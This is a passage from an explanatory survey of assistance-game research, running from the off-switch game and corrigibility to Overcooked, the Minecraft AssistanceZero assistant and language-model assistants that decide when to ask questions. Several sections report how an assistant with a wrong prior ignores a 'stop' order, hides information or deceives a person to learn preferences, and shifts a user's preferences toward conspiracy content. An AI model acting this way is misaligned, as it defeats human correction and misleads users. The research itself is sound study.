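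In the soup-or-salad example (10 for the right help, −20 for the wrong help), fetching stock at once is worth 4 if the assistant is 80% sure the cook wants soup. Announcing the plan and waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because a cook who wants salad will stop the assistant and avoid the −20. Even with a penalty of 3 for the burden on the cook, waiting is worth 5. The gain is again the value of information, which here comes from whether the cook allows the action.

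The argument holds only if the person's decision depends on U. If lightning had a fixed chance of disabling the assistant, the assistant would learn nothing from it about the cook's wishes, so it would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed.

The assistant also has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. At a belief of 0.98, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting 9.8, so the assistant should act without asking if interrupting the cook lowers the payoff by more than 0.4. If the cook gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e at a belief of 0.8, and the assistant should wait as long as e is below one third. At 0.98, it should wait only if e is below about 4 per cent. An assistant that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes it is right not to defer, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking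 a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

### When the assistant's model is wrong

*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's objection that an assistant can resist correction even inside an assistance game if it has a wrong prior about what people value or how rational they are. Suppose the cook wants salad, but the assistant is confident that the cook wants soup, with a prior of 0.999, and thinks the cook gives the wrong answer one time in 20. It fetches stock without waiting. If the cook shouts "stop", its belief falls only to 0.98, so it treats the order as a mistake and carries on. With a prior of 0.8, the same order would have reduced its belief to 0.17.

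The assistant may also be unable to represent what the person cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that an assistant whose model leaves out features of the person's values obeys less than it should, while irrelevant extra features make it obey more. An assistant that has the right features and acts on its best-fitting estimate of the person's values should nearly always obey the first order. The paper therefore proposes that an assistant inclined to disobey that order can infer that its model is missing something and become obedient. This check is useful for detecting missing features, but it doesn't detect every wrong assumption about human error. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that an assistant that ignored the person's learning could be worse than no assistant.

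An assistant that always obeyed would avoid these failures, but it could never do better than the person's orders. Other proposals make deference part of the assistant's objective rather than relying on uncertainty about the task to produce it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of reward functions that guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where both sides may have incomplete information. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to turn a goal into one that accepts updates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. These proposals are more promising when the assistant's prior about the task is wrong, but the designer has to specify deference correctly instead of deriving it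 from the goal of helping.

### When the person cannot see everything

The off-switch argument depends on the person being able to tell whether an action is good. If the cook can't tell and approves everything, the approval gives the assistant no information, so waiting is worth 4, the same as acting.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) showed in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant may withhold information from a person even when it fully shares their goal. In one example, someone wants to install a software package from a list of up to ten versions. Only the assistant knows which ones work with the rest of the system, and it can only hide versions from the list, so its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones.

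Whether this leaves the person less informed depends on what they know about the assistant. Someone who knows the assistant's policy can tell that every version still on the list is compatible, which the full list would not have shown. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole withholds nothing in this sense. If the assistant can send messages freely, it doesn't need to hide anything at all. They caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

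An assistant may also deceive someone to find out what they want. In another example, a person has to choose between two computers, both with fast ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look like a graphics machine to learn which kind the person prefers, so that it can choose for them later. It would not have this reason to deceive if the person could state their preference. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be cumbersome, but the assistant would learn as much from one question as from one false choice.

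Human error gives the assistant a different reason to withhold detail. Suppose one of two commands is useless and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual lists the values, while a summary only identifies the better command, so the person expects it to be worth 4. Under the Boltzmann model with β at 1, the person earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. With the manual, the person makes more mistakes when the better command is worth 1 and fewer when it is worth 7, but the extra mistakes lose more than the avoided ones save. The difference is small and depends on the Boltzmann formula, under which people often choose the wrong command when little is at stake, even if they know for certain which is better.

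### When the assistant can change the goal

The goal in an assistance game stays fixed, but people's preferences change, and an assistant can influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an assistant shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at 100. An assistant that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

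Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it doesn't count the trust the user loses later.

Using Bob's original preferences throughout would protect him, but the same rule can fail other people. Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and found a weakness in each:

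| Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the assistant | Gives no credit for helping them improve on that, and can still reward influence |
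| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves the assistant nothing to do |
| The person at the next step only | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the assistant can do |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every possible version, all of whom must be at least as well off as without the assistant | Often permits only inaction |

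Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition will work everywhere, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

An assistant's influence over a person also weakens the case for deference. The off-switch argument gives the assistant a reason to follow the person's judgement, but not a reason to avoid changing it. For example, an assistant that waits for Bob's permission before showing him conspiracy theories will get that permission if it has already converted him.

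## From 2019: learned models of people and planning at scale

The assistance games that researchers could solve exactly had a few ingredients and a handful of recipes, and their simulated people followed a formula. Larger tasks needed faster planners and human models that resembled real people. From 2019, researchers increasingly used neural networks for both.

Self-play, in which a program learns by playing with copies of itself, needs no human model and had already produced programs that beat human experts at Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that self-play would work less well for helping people. A program that expects perfect play can only benefit from an opponent's mistakes, but it does worse when a partner makes them. In one of their examples, a program chooses a move that would earn the team 8 points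 if its partner replied perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and the team gets 1 point.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. Both players know the goal, so the assistant only has to predict what the person will do.

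The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained a network on half of the recordings to imitate the players and used it as the human model. An assistant then learned by trial and error to score well when playing with this model. The researchers compared this assistant with one trained by self-play and one trained in a small population of programs.

Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of the three assistants. The assistant trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. It beat both other assistants in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. The self-play assistant behaved rigidly. In one kitchen it used only one of the two pots, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen it usually kept going round in one direction, bumping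 into people until they gave way.

Carroll and colleagues left 41 games out of their analysis, many because the person seemed to be testing the assistant's limits instead of cooking. When the uncooperative games were included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

The human model also behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so the assistant may have improved because it met more situations in training rather than because the model resembled people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might do better if one assistant trained on many different kitchens.

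Later results supported this explanation more strongly than they had expected. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play programs separately and saved each one at the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained an assistant to work with all 96 versions. In a study with 114 people, it scored higher than an assistant trained with a human model, and people preferred it. When the assistant was trained without the less skilled versions, the average number of soups delivered with a simulated person fell from 10.6 to 4.7. However, the human model used to train the other assistant had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, so a better model might have narrowed the gap.

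Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the explanation directly by pairing self-play programs that had not trained together. In the ring-shaped kitchen, programs averaged 214 points with their own copies and 96 with new partners. The researchers then started training games from situations that arise between new partners, although each program still trained only with itself. The average score with new partners rose to 198. Gessler and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar situations caused most of the failures, and that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. However, they drew this evidence from pairs of programs, without human players.

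Training on many kitchens also helped. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained a program through self-play across a huge range of generated kitchens. It scored higher with real people than programs that had trained with many partners in a single kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. In November 2026 they reported that 73 people scored higher with the resulting assistant than with five others, in two kitchens not used in its training. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

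The comparison did not include an assistant trained with a model of recorded players, so it does not show whether human data would still help. Programs still work less well with people than with other programs. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study with 40 participants, teams of a person and a program generally scored lower than teams of two programs.

Training with varied partners can therefore make up for a poor human model when everyone wants the same known thing, but it helps less when the person wants something that no training partner wanted. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An assistant trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues added onions anyway, which made the player's tomato soup worthless.

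### A house the assistant cannot see

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues combined a learned human model with a goal hidden from the assistant. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that only the person can see. The two cannot talk, so the assistant has to work out the design from what the person builds.

The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The team earns 1 point for each change that brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses 1 for each change that takes it further away.

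Fern and colleagues' folder predictor had 226 possible goals, whereas this game has about 10⁴⁰⁰. No planner could list them all and update each one's probability by Bayes' rule. But houses have regular structure, so a few blocks of a wall reveal a lot about the rest. Some work, such as digging out the foundations, requires almost no knowledge of the design.

### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do nothing

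Laidlaw and colleagues held the human model fixed and first tried to solve the resulting POMDP with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. In PPO, the assistant plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards than expected. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but contributed nothing when it couldn't.

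At the start of training, the assistant has learned nothing about houses, and most of the blocks it places are wrong. If a block has a 0.3 chance of being right, placing it has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while doing nothing has an expected reward of 0. An assistant trained with PPO therefore learns to stop building before it has learned to predict the design. The rewards are also very noisy, because the shared score depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's.

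The researchers tried several remedies. Removing the network's memory raised the assistant's share of the house from 0 to 2.2 per cent. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions raised it to 3.5 per cent, and an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block raised it to 7.2 per cent.

Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous. Suppose a house needs 100 more blocks, each worth one point. Under a shared reward, the team earns 100 points no matter who places them. But if the assistant is rewarded only for blocks it places itself, it misses a point for every block the person places, so it has a reason to keep the person from building.

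### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates predicting the design from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can work out the result of any move from the rules. The assistant can't, because the result depends on what the person does next and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. Its network therefore has four outputs, or "heads", all based on the history of the game so far:

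- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant might take, with promising actions rated higher.
- The value head estimates how much reward the team can still expect.
- The goal head gives, for each position in the grid, the probability of each type of block in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

The goal head removes the need to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. If it gives a 0.7 probability that a position should hold brick, placing a brick there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The network's memory replaces an explicit Bayesian update. When the person places a brick, the network can raise the probability of brick along the whole wall.

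To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible continuations of the game:

1. From the current history h, it picks the action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average result of a in earlier simulations, π is the policy head's probability, N(h) is the number of simulated choices made from h so far, and N(h, a) is how many of those were a. The constant c sets how much the search favours promising actions that it has seldom tried.
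2. It draws an action for the person at random, using the probabilities from the human-action head.
3. It works out the new state of the building and estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not simulated before. It then uses the value head to estimate the remaining reward, and updates the averages for every action along the way.

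Because the simulated person acts at every step, the search can find ways to complement the person's work. If the person is very likely to place the next corner block, the assistant gains more by starting on another wall than by walking to the same corner. The simulated history also includes the assistant's actions, so the network can predict how the person will respond to them.

During training, the assistant plays thousands of games with the human model. The training program has access to the blueprint and the simulated person's actions, so it can correct the goal and human-action heads directly. The policy head learns to copy the search's choices.

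With a simulated person who imitated real players, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and used only the policy head, so it needed the search only during training. An assistant trained without memory made no useful contribution.

### Which human model?

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 games, half of them with an experienced player as the assistant. They used these recordings to build and test several human models. Two models only maximized reward, one trained with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO version approximates the Boltzmann model. Other models imitated the recorded players.

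A third type, piKL, combines imitation with search. Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for modelling strong human players of games. It runs the same kind of search as AlphaZero, but the imitation model supplies the probabilities that guide it. This is roughly the same as choosing the policy π that maximizes

expected reward − λ · D(π, imitation)

where D measures how far π departs from the imitation model and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. Fern and colleagues had worked in the opposite direction, starting from a model of competent behaviour and correcting it with observations.

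The table compares the models with real people building alone. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
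| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's actual next action a probability of about 15 per cent. The PPO model typically gave it a probability of about 1 in 200,000. People pause, wander and build in an order that suits them, and a model that predicts efficient building gives this behaviour almost no probability.

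The imitation model predicts single actions best but builds too slowly. Its small errors add up and lead it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. Carroll and colleagues had the same problem in Overcooked. Their imitation models sometimes repeated an action forever, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck model move at random.

piKL loses a little accuracy on single actions and builds at nearly the speed of real people. The close match is partly by design, because the researchers chose the weight on imitation with people's speed in mind. A lower weight made the model faster than people, and a higher one made it slower. This version of piKL also plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so the simulated person doesn't deliberately leave work for the assistant.

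The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with piKL models did best, and those trained with reward-only models did worst.

### Sixteen people and a Minecraft assistant

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used piKL as the simulated person. They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. One predicted what a person would build next and built it for them, much as code-completion tools do. The other began with the same training and then learned to imitate the experienced human assistant in the recordings. This second step resembles supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on examples of good answers.

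| Assistant | Person's actions | House finished | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Predicts the person | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person 27 per cent of their actions, while the imitators saved about 2 per cent. The second imitator learned from only nine games with a human assistant, so more recordings might have improved it, though the researchers did try 540 combinations of training settings for it. They did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step in training language models, because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge.

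Sixteen people then built houses with the assistants. Each person built the same house five times, the first time for practice. The other four times, in varying order, they built alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who, like the assistants, couldn't see the blueprint. Participants did not know which assistant they had. They rated the helpfulness of the imitator at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

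AssistanceZero's response to corrections impressed participants most. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This made its mistake easy to undo, as Horvitz had wanted for wrong guesses.

The count of actions includes removing the assistant's wrong blocks, but not the distraction of watching it build. The reward doesn't penalize interruptions. The assistant also couldn't ask questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have known when to ask. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language-model assistants in a similar way, with chat messages as the actions and a description of the task as the hidden goal. An assistant that had to complete such a task over several messages would have a reason to ask what the person meant.

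### When the human model is wrong

Carroll and colleagues tested a planner in Overcooked that searched for near-optimal plans given its model of the partner. It did well when the model was exactly right, but could do badly when the model was only fairly good. When the model came from one set of recordings and the simulated partner from another, the planner and partner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, partly because neither ever acted at random.

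A wrong model causes a different kind of problem when the goal is hidden, because the assistant can conclude the opposite of what it should. Suppose someone moved the bowls to the upper cupboard and the pots to the lower one last night. The cook opens the upper cupboard.

The assistant knows about the change and assumes that the cook does too. Its model of the cook gives a 0.94 probability of opening the upper cupboard if the cook wants salad, and 0.06 if the cook wants soup. When the cook opens it, the assistant's belief in salad rises from 0.5 to 0.94. With the earlier rewards (10 for the right help, −20 for the wrong help, and −3 for asking a question), fetching lettuce has an expected reward of 8.2 and asking has 7, so the assistant fetches the lettuce.

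Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the cook doesn't know about the change. A cook who doesn't know will go to the upper cupboard for a pot. The probability of opening that cupboard is then 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.68 for a cook who wants salad, and 0.32 for one who wants soup. The belief in salad should be only 0.68, which makes fetching lettuce worth about 0.3, so the assistant should have asked.

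If the cook certainly doesn't know, opening the upper cupboard is strong evidence that the cook wants soup, and the assistant should assign soup a probability of 0.94. In the Boltzmann model, no positive β makes this action evidence for soup. A lower β only makes the assistant less sure that the cook wants salad, which may lead it to ask. To reach the correct belief, the assistant has to model what the cook believes as well as what the cook wants.

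### People who forget

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts sensibly on a faulty memory. At each step, the person forgets each relevant thing they have seen with probability θ. They form a belief from what they still remember, and their next action follows a Boltzmann model based on that belief. The person's mistakes therefore follow a pattern that an assistant can learn.

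The test used a simulated T-shaped maze. A simulated person has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, walk up the corridor and turn towards the matching object at the top. With θ at 0, the person looks once and goes straight to the correct end. At 0.4, they look several times before leaving. At 0.7, they sometimes forget on the way and go back to check. At 1, they guess without looking.

Looking several times makes sense for someone who forgets. If the chance of forgetting a memory at each step, θ, is 0.4, a single memory survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or 0.22. With three separate memories of the same age, the chance that at least one survives is 0.52. Under a human model with perfect memory, the extra looks would be wasted moves.

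To estimate θ, the assistant keeps a set of candidate values and, for each one, several guesses about what the person remembers. After each action the person takes, it gives more weight to the candidates under which that action was likely. In simulations, the average error in θ fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps. Some values were hard to tell apart at first, because a person with θ at 0.4 often behaves like one with θ at 0.6.

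Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the person of something they had seen, or tell them what to do. The assistant received a small penalty for a reminder and a larger one for an instruction. The simulated person always trusted reminders but followed instructions only when unsure.

The assistant rarely interrupted people with θ at 0.3 or below. It gave more reminders and instructions to people with moderate memory loss, often just before the turn. For people with θ at 0.9 or above, it relied more on instructions. The rate of forgetting explains most of this pattern, since a reminder given two steps before the turn is still remembered with probability 0.36 if θ is 0.4, but only 0.01 if θ is 0.9.

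These results come entirely from simulated people, whose memories worked exactly as the assistant assumed. The assistant was also given where the person needed to go, so it had to infer only what they remembered. In a kitchen, it would have to infer the person's goal as well. A cook who returns to a cupboard may have forgotten what was in it or may have decided on another dish, and the assistant might need to watch many more actions, or ask a question, to tell which.

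### Keeping options open

An assistant could avoid these errors by not inferring a goal at all, and simply making it easier for the person to do whatever they want. One way to measure this is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005 as a measure of how much control someone has over their surroundings. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed that assistants should try to increase the person's empowerment. It is

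E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the person's next few actions, S′ is the state they lead to, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much the resulting state reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If every action has a certain effect, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

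Suppose a cook can make two dishes while the pantry is locked and eight once it is open. Counting each dish as one state, unlocking the pantry raises the cook's empowerment from 1 bit to 3. The assistant should unlock the pantry whether the cook wants soup or salad, and it needs no model of how cooks choose between them.

The assistant can help people start tasks, but finishing a task usually closes off other options, which gives the assistant a reason not to help. If a cook has chopped vegetables that could be used for soup or salad, pouring stock over them brings the soup closer but rules out the salad. The cook's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0, so the assistant won't pour the stock even if it is almost certain that the cook wants soup.

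Empowerment also treats all options as equally valuable. A choice of 16 napkin colours counts as 4 bits, while a choice between soup and salad counts as 1, so an assistant that could provide only one of these choices would offer the napkin colours. A designer can tell it to ignore napkins, but deciding which differences matter brings back part of the problem of knowing what the person wants.

When people share a kitchen, increasing one person's options can reduce another's. If the assistant keeps the only stove free for one cook, the other can't make soup.

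An assistant that infers goals can give help that suits every goal it is considering. AssistanceZero can dig foundations before it knows the design, and Javdani and colleagues' robot arm moves forward when both cups are ahead. Unlike an assistant that only keeps options open, both can also finish the job once the goal becomes clear. Empowerment is therefore most useful early in a task, when the assistant has no reliable list of goals or model of the person, and the person has not yet had to commit to anything.

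## From 2022: language-model assistants that decide when to ask

The Minecraft assistant had to work out from the first few walls what house the person was building, because the person couldn't describe it and the assistant couldn't ask. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people got used to typing what they wanted in ordinary sentences, and an assistant could reply with a question about anything.

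The telephone dialogue managers of the 2000s needed designers to define the possible goals beforehand, but nobody can list in advance every goal that someone might type. *PersonaForge* (2026) analyzed about 16,000 sessions with AI agents and found that users rarely give a complete specification at the start. A language model can list plausible goals for each new request, estimate how likely someone with each goal would be to use those words, and ask a question whose answer distinguishes the goals.

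### Reading words and actions together

CLIPS, which Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lance Ying and colleagues describe in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, uses a language model for only one of these jobs, judging the words. It assumes that the person makes a plan for both of them, acts on it, and may say part of it aloud. The assistant then works backwards:

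1. For each possible goal, it computes a joint plan for the person and itself, using a Boltzmann model.
2. It lists short requests that someone with this plan might make, and the language model gives the probability that they would phrase one of them in the words the person used.
3. It multiplies its belief in each goal by the probability of those words and by the probability of the person's actions, as Bayes' rule requires.
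4. It chooses its own action by QMDP.

In the kitchen, the cook takes a pot, which raises the assistant's belief that the cook wants soup to 0.8. The cook then says, "Can you get me the greens?", which could mean leeks for soup or lettuce for salad. If cooks who want salad are twice as likely to say this as cooks who want soup, the odds on soup fall from 4:1 to 2:1 and the belief falls to 0.67. That still favors leeks, whereas an assistant that went by the words alone would have fetched lettuce.

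Like Javdani and colleagues' robot arm, the assistant does not treat its own actions as evidence about the person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that otherwise, an assistant that had done nothing so far might infer from its own inaction that the goal required no help.

CLIPS was tested on 30 puzzles, in which someone needs keys to reach one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 simulated household tasks. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal.

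| | Key puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |
| Human judges | 0.67 | – |

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, received the final picture of each puzzle and the same rules as the 100 human judges. It did little better than guessing among the four gems. Assistants that took the instruction literally needed plans about one and a half times as long as those of CLIPS. Today's models would probably beat GPT-4V on these puzzles, so the more lasting result is that using both the instruction and the person's actions worked better than using only one.

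CLIPS still needs a list of goals short enough to go through one by one and, like other QMDP planners, it never asks the human a question. If the assistant gives soup a probability of 0.67, then under the earlier payoffs fetching leeks is worth 0 and asking is worth 7. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left asking questions to future work.

### A calibrated cut-off for asking

KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues published in 2023, lets a robot ask. Someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes several possible next steps, plus an option for "something else", and gives each a probability. The robot can't take these probabilities at face value, so it uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from examples with known answers:

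1. The designers collect, say, 99 scenes like those the robot will face, and record the probability that the language model gave to the right option in each.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10 per cent, sort the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest, and take the 90th as the cut-off.
3. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the cut-off.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

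With a cut-off of 0.25, the robot asks if the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.6 and the metal one 0.3. It acts if the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.05.

The right option will survive in at least 90 per cent of new scenes, provided they come from the same source as the 99. This is because the new scene's probability for its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being in the top 90. This holds however poor the language model's probabilities are, but a worse model produces a lower cut-off, so more options survive and the assistant asks more questions.

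But the cut-off ignores how much harm a mistake does. The robot accepts the same error rate for putting a metal bowl in the microwave as for choosing the wrong brand of water. Horvitz's rule for LookOut did weigh the harm but, unlike the cut-off, required accurate probabilities.

### Finding a question worth answering

When several options remain, the assistant still has to decide what to ask. A common method for coding assistants is to write several programs that fit the request and see where they behave differently.

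Someone asks for an export button on a sales report. Half the sample programs make the button blue and half make it green. One in five includes customers' addresses in the exported file. Asking about the colour would remove more uncertainty (1 bit) than asking about the addresses (0.72 bits). But if a wrong colour loses 1 point and a wrong guess about the addresses loses 50, the expected loss from guessing is 0.5 points for the colour and 10 for the addresses. If answering a question takes 3 points' worth of the person's time, the assistant should ask about the addresses and pick a colour itself.

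An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, built questions from disagreements between sample programs, but according to *CONTRA* (2026), many of its questions were unnecessary. *CONTRA* keeps only questions whose answers would change what the program does, and uses each answer to choose the next question or stop. With four language models, it balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than the other methods compared. It also did better on this measure than two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenHands, running on the same language model.

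### Training over whole conversations

Developers usually train language models by scoring single replies, and a reply that asks a question doesn't yet give the user what they asked for. *PersonaForge* describes a deployed assistant whose training data consisted entirely of single exchanges.

CollabLLM, which Shirley Wu and colleagues published in 2025, scores each candidate reply by simulating the conversation that might follow. A second language model plays the user for a few turns, and the simulation is repeated several times. The training program averages the quality of the results, subtracts a penalty for length, and makes high-scoring replies more likely. These simulations are like the rollouts in hidden-goal planners, but CollabLLM uses them during training. In a study with 201 people, CollabLLM increased users' satisfaction and reduced the time they spent.

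Such simulations become too slow when each one involves fixing a real program. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) therefore trained a small model, CLARITI, by scoring its questions on four criteria instead of on whether the fix worked. A set of questions scores well if the bug report does not already answer them, they are specific to the bug, the person can probably answer them, and they cover the kinds of information that most affect success. Among those kinds, error messages and similar details had the highest weight. A separate coding agent then tried to fix 250 bugs from incomplete reports, with a simulated person answering CLARITI's questions.

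| Who asked | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by only three bugs fixed, so CLARITI's gain is in saving the person time. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the share of bugs fixed fell to 24.4 per cent, barely better than asking no questions. Even with that reward, only about 37 per cent of CLARITI's questions had answers in the full report, so a real person might be able to answer one in three.

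An assistant can also score well on asking about vague instructions by asking every time, so *CLEAT* (2026), another trained method, uses two measures. Its assistant asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it decided correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of cases. Other methods that asked at similar rates were noticeably worse at deciding when to ask.

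### Task alignment as a POMDP

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (July 2026), Dai, He and colleagues separated finding out what someone wants from doing it. The hidden state consists of the exact task, which never changes, and what the person currently has in mind, which starts vague and becomes more specific as they talk. The assistant sees only the conversation. At each turn it replies and can also commit, which ends the conversation and starts the work.

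The tasks were shopping, professional documents and command-line work. In one, a simulated person who needs a particular toy excavator starts with "I need something to keep him busy." After each turn, the researchers asked the assistant to rank 15 possible tasks, one of which was right. They did this in a separate conversation so they could follow its guesses without revealing the options in the main one. For some models, they also measured confidence by labelling the options with letters, reshuffling them every turn and reading the probability the model assigned to each letter.

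The score for a conversation is

1.5 × rank − 0.02 × turns

where rank is 1 if the right task comes first and 0 if it comes last. Moving the right task up one place is worth 0.107, so a question pays for itself if it moves the task up by a fifth of a place on average. Under this score, an assistant should go on asking for as long as the answers tell it almost anything.

When people started with the vaguest requests, the 14 models put the right task first in 22 per cent of shopping conversations, 28 per cent of those about documents and 32 per cent of those about command-line work. Guessing would be right 7 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 committed earliest, after 1.2 to 2.4 turns on average depending on the kind of task. The Gemini and Claude models took about four to six turns, and the small Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine.

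Staying in the conversation did not by itself make a model accurate. In shopping, Qwen3.5-9B was right 16 per cent of the time, little better than GPT-5.4 at 13 per cent, while the larger Qwen3.5-35B reached 54 per cent. Shopping skill did not explain the differences, since all 14 models did about equally well when they knew what to buy. However, the researchers ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and stronger models have come out since.

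Fifty people then took the assistant's place for five products and found the right one 48 per cent of the time. The best model found it 37 per cent of the time, but there were so few conversations that the gap could be due to chance. A second test gives clearer evidence. In it, the models read the human assistants' conversations and guessed from those, and the median success rate rose from about 25 to 49.5 per cent, which suggests that the models could interpret good answers but did not ask the questions that produced them.

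The paper also gives average scores that place people below every model, but the scores for people and models don't seem to share a scale. For one product, dog treats, two thirds of people ranked the right item first. With at most 15 turns, the formula then gives an average of at least 0.70, but the paper reports 0.675.

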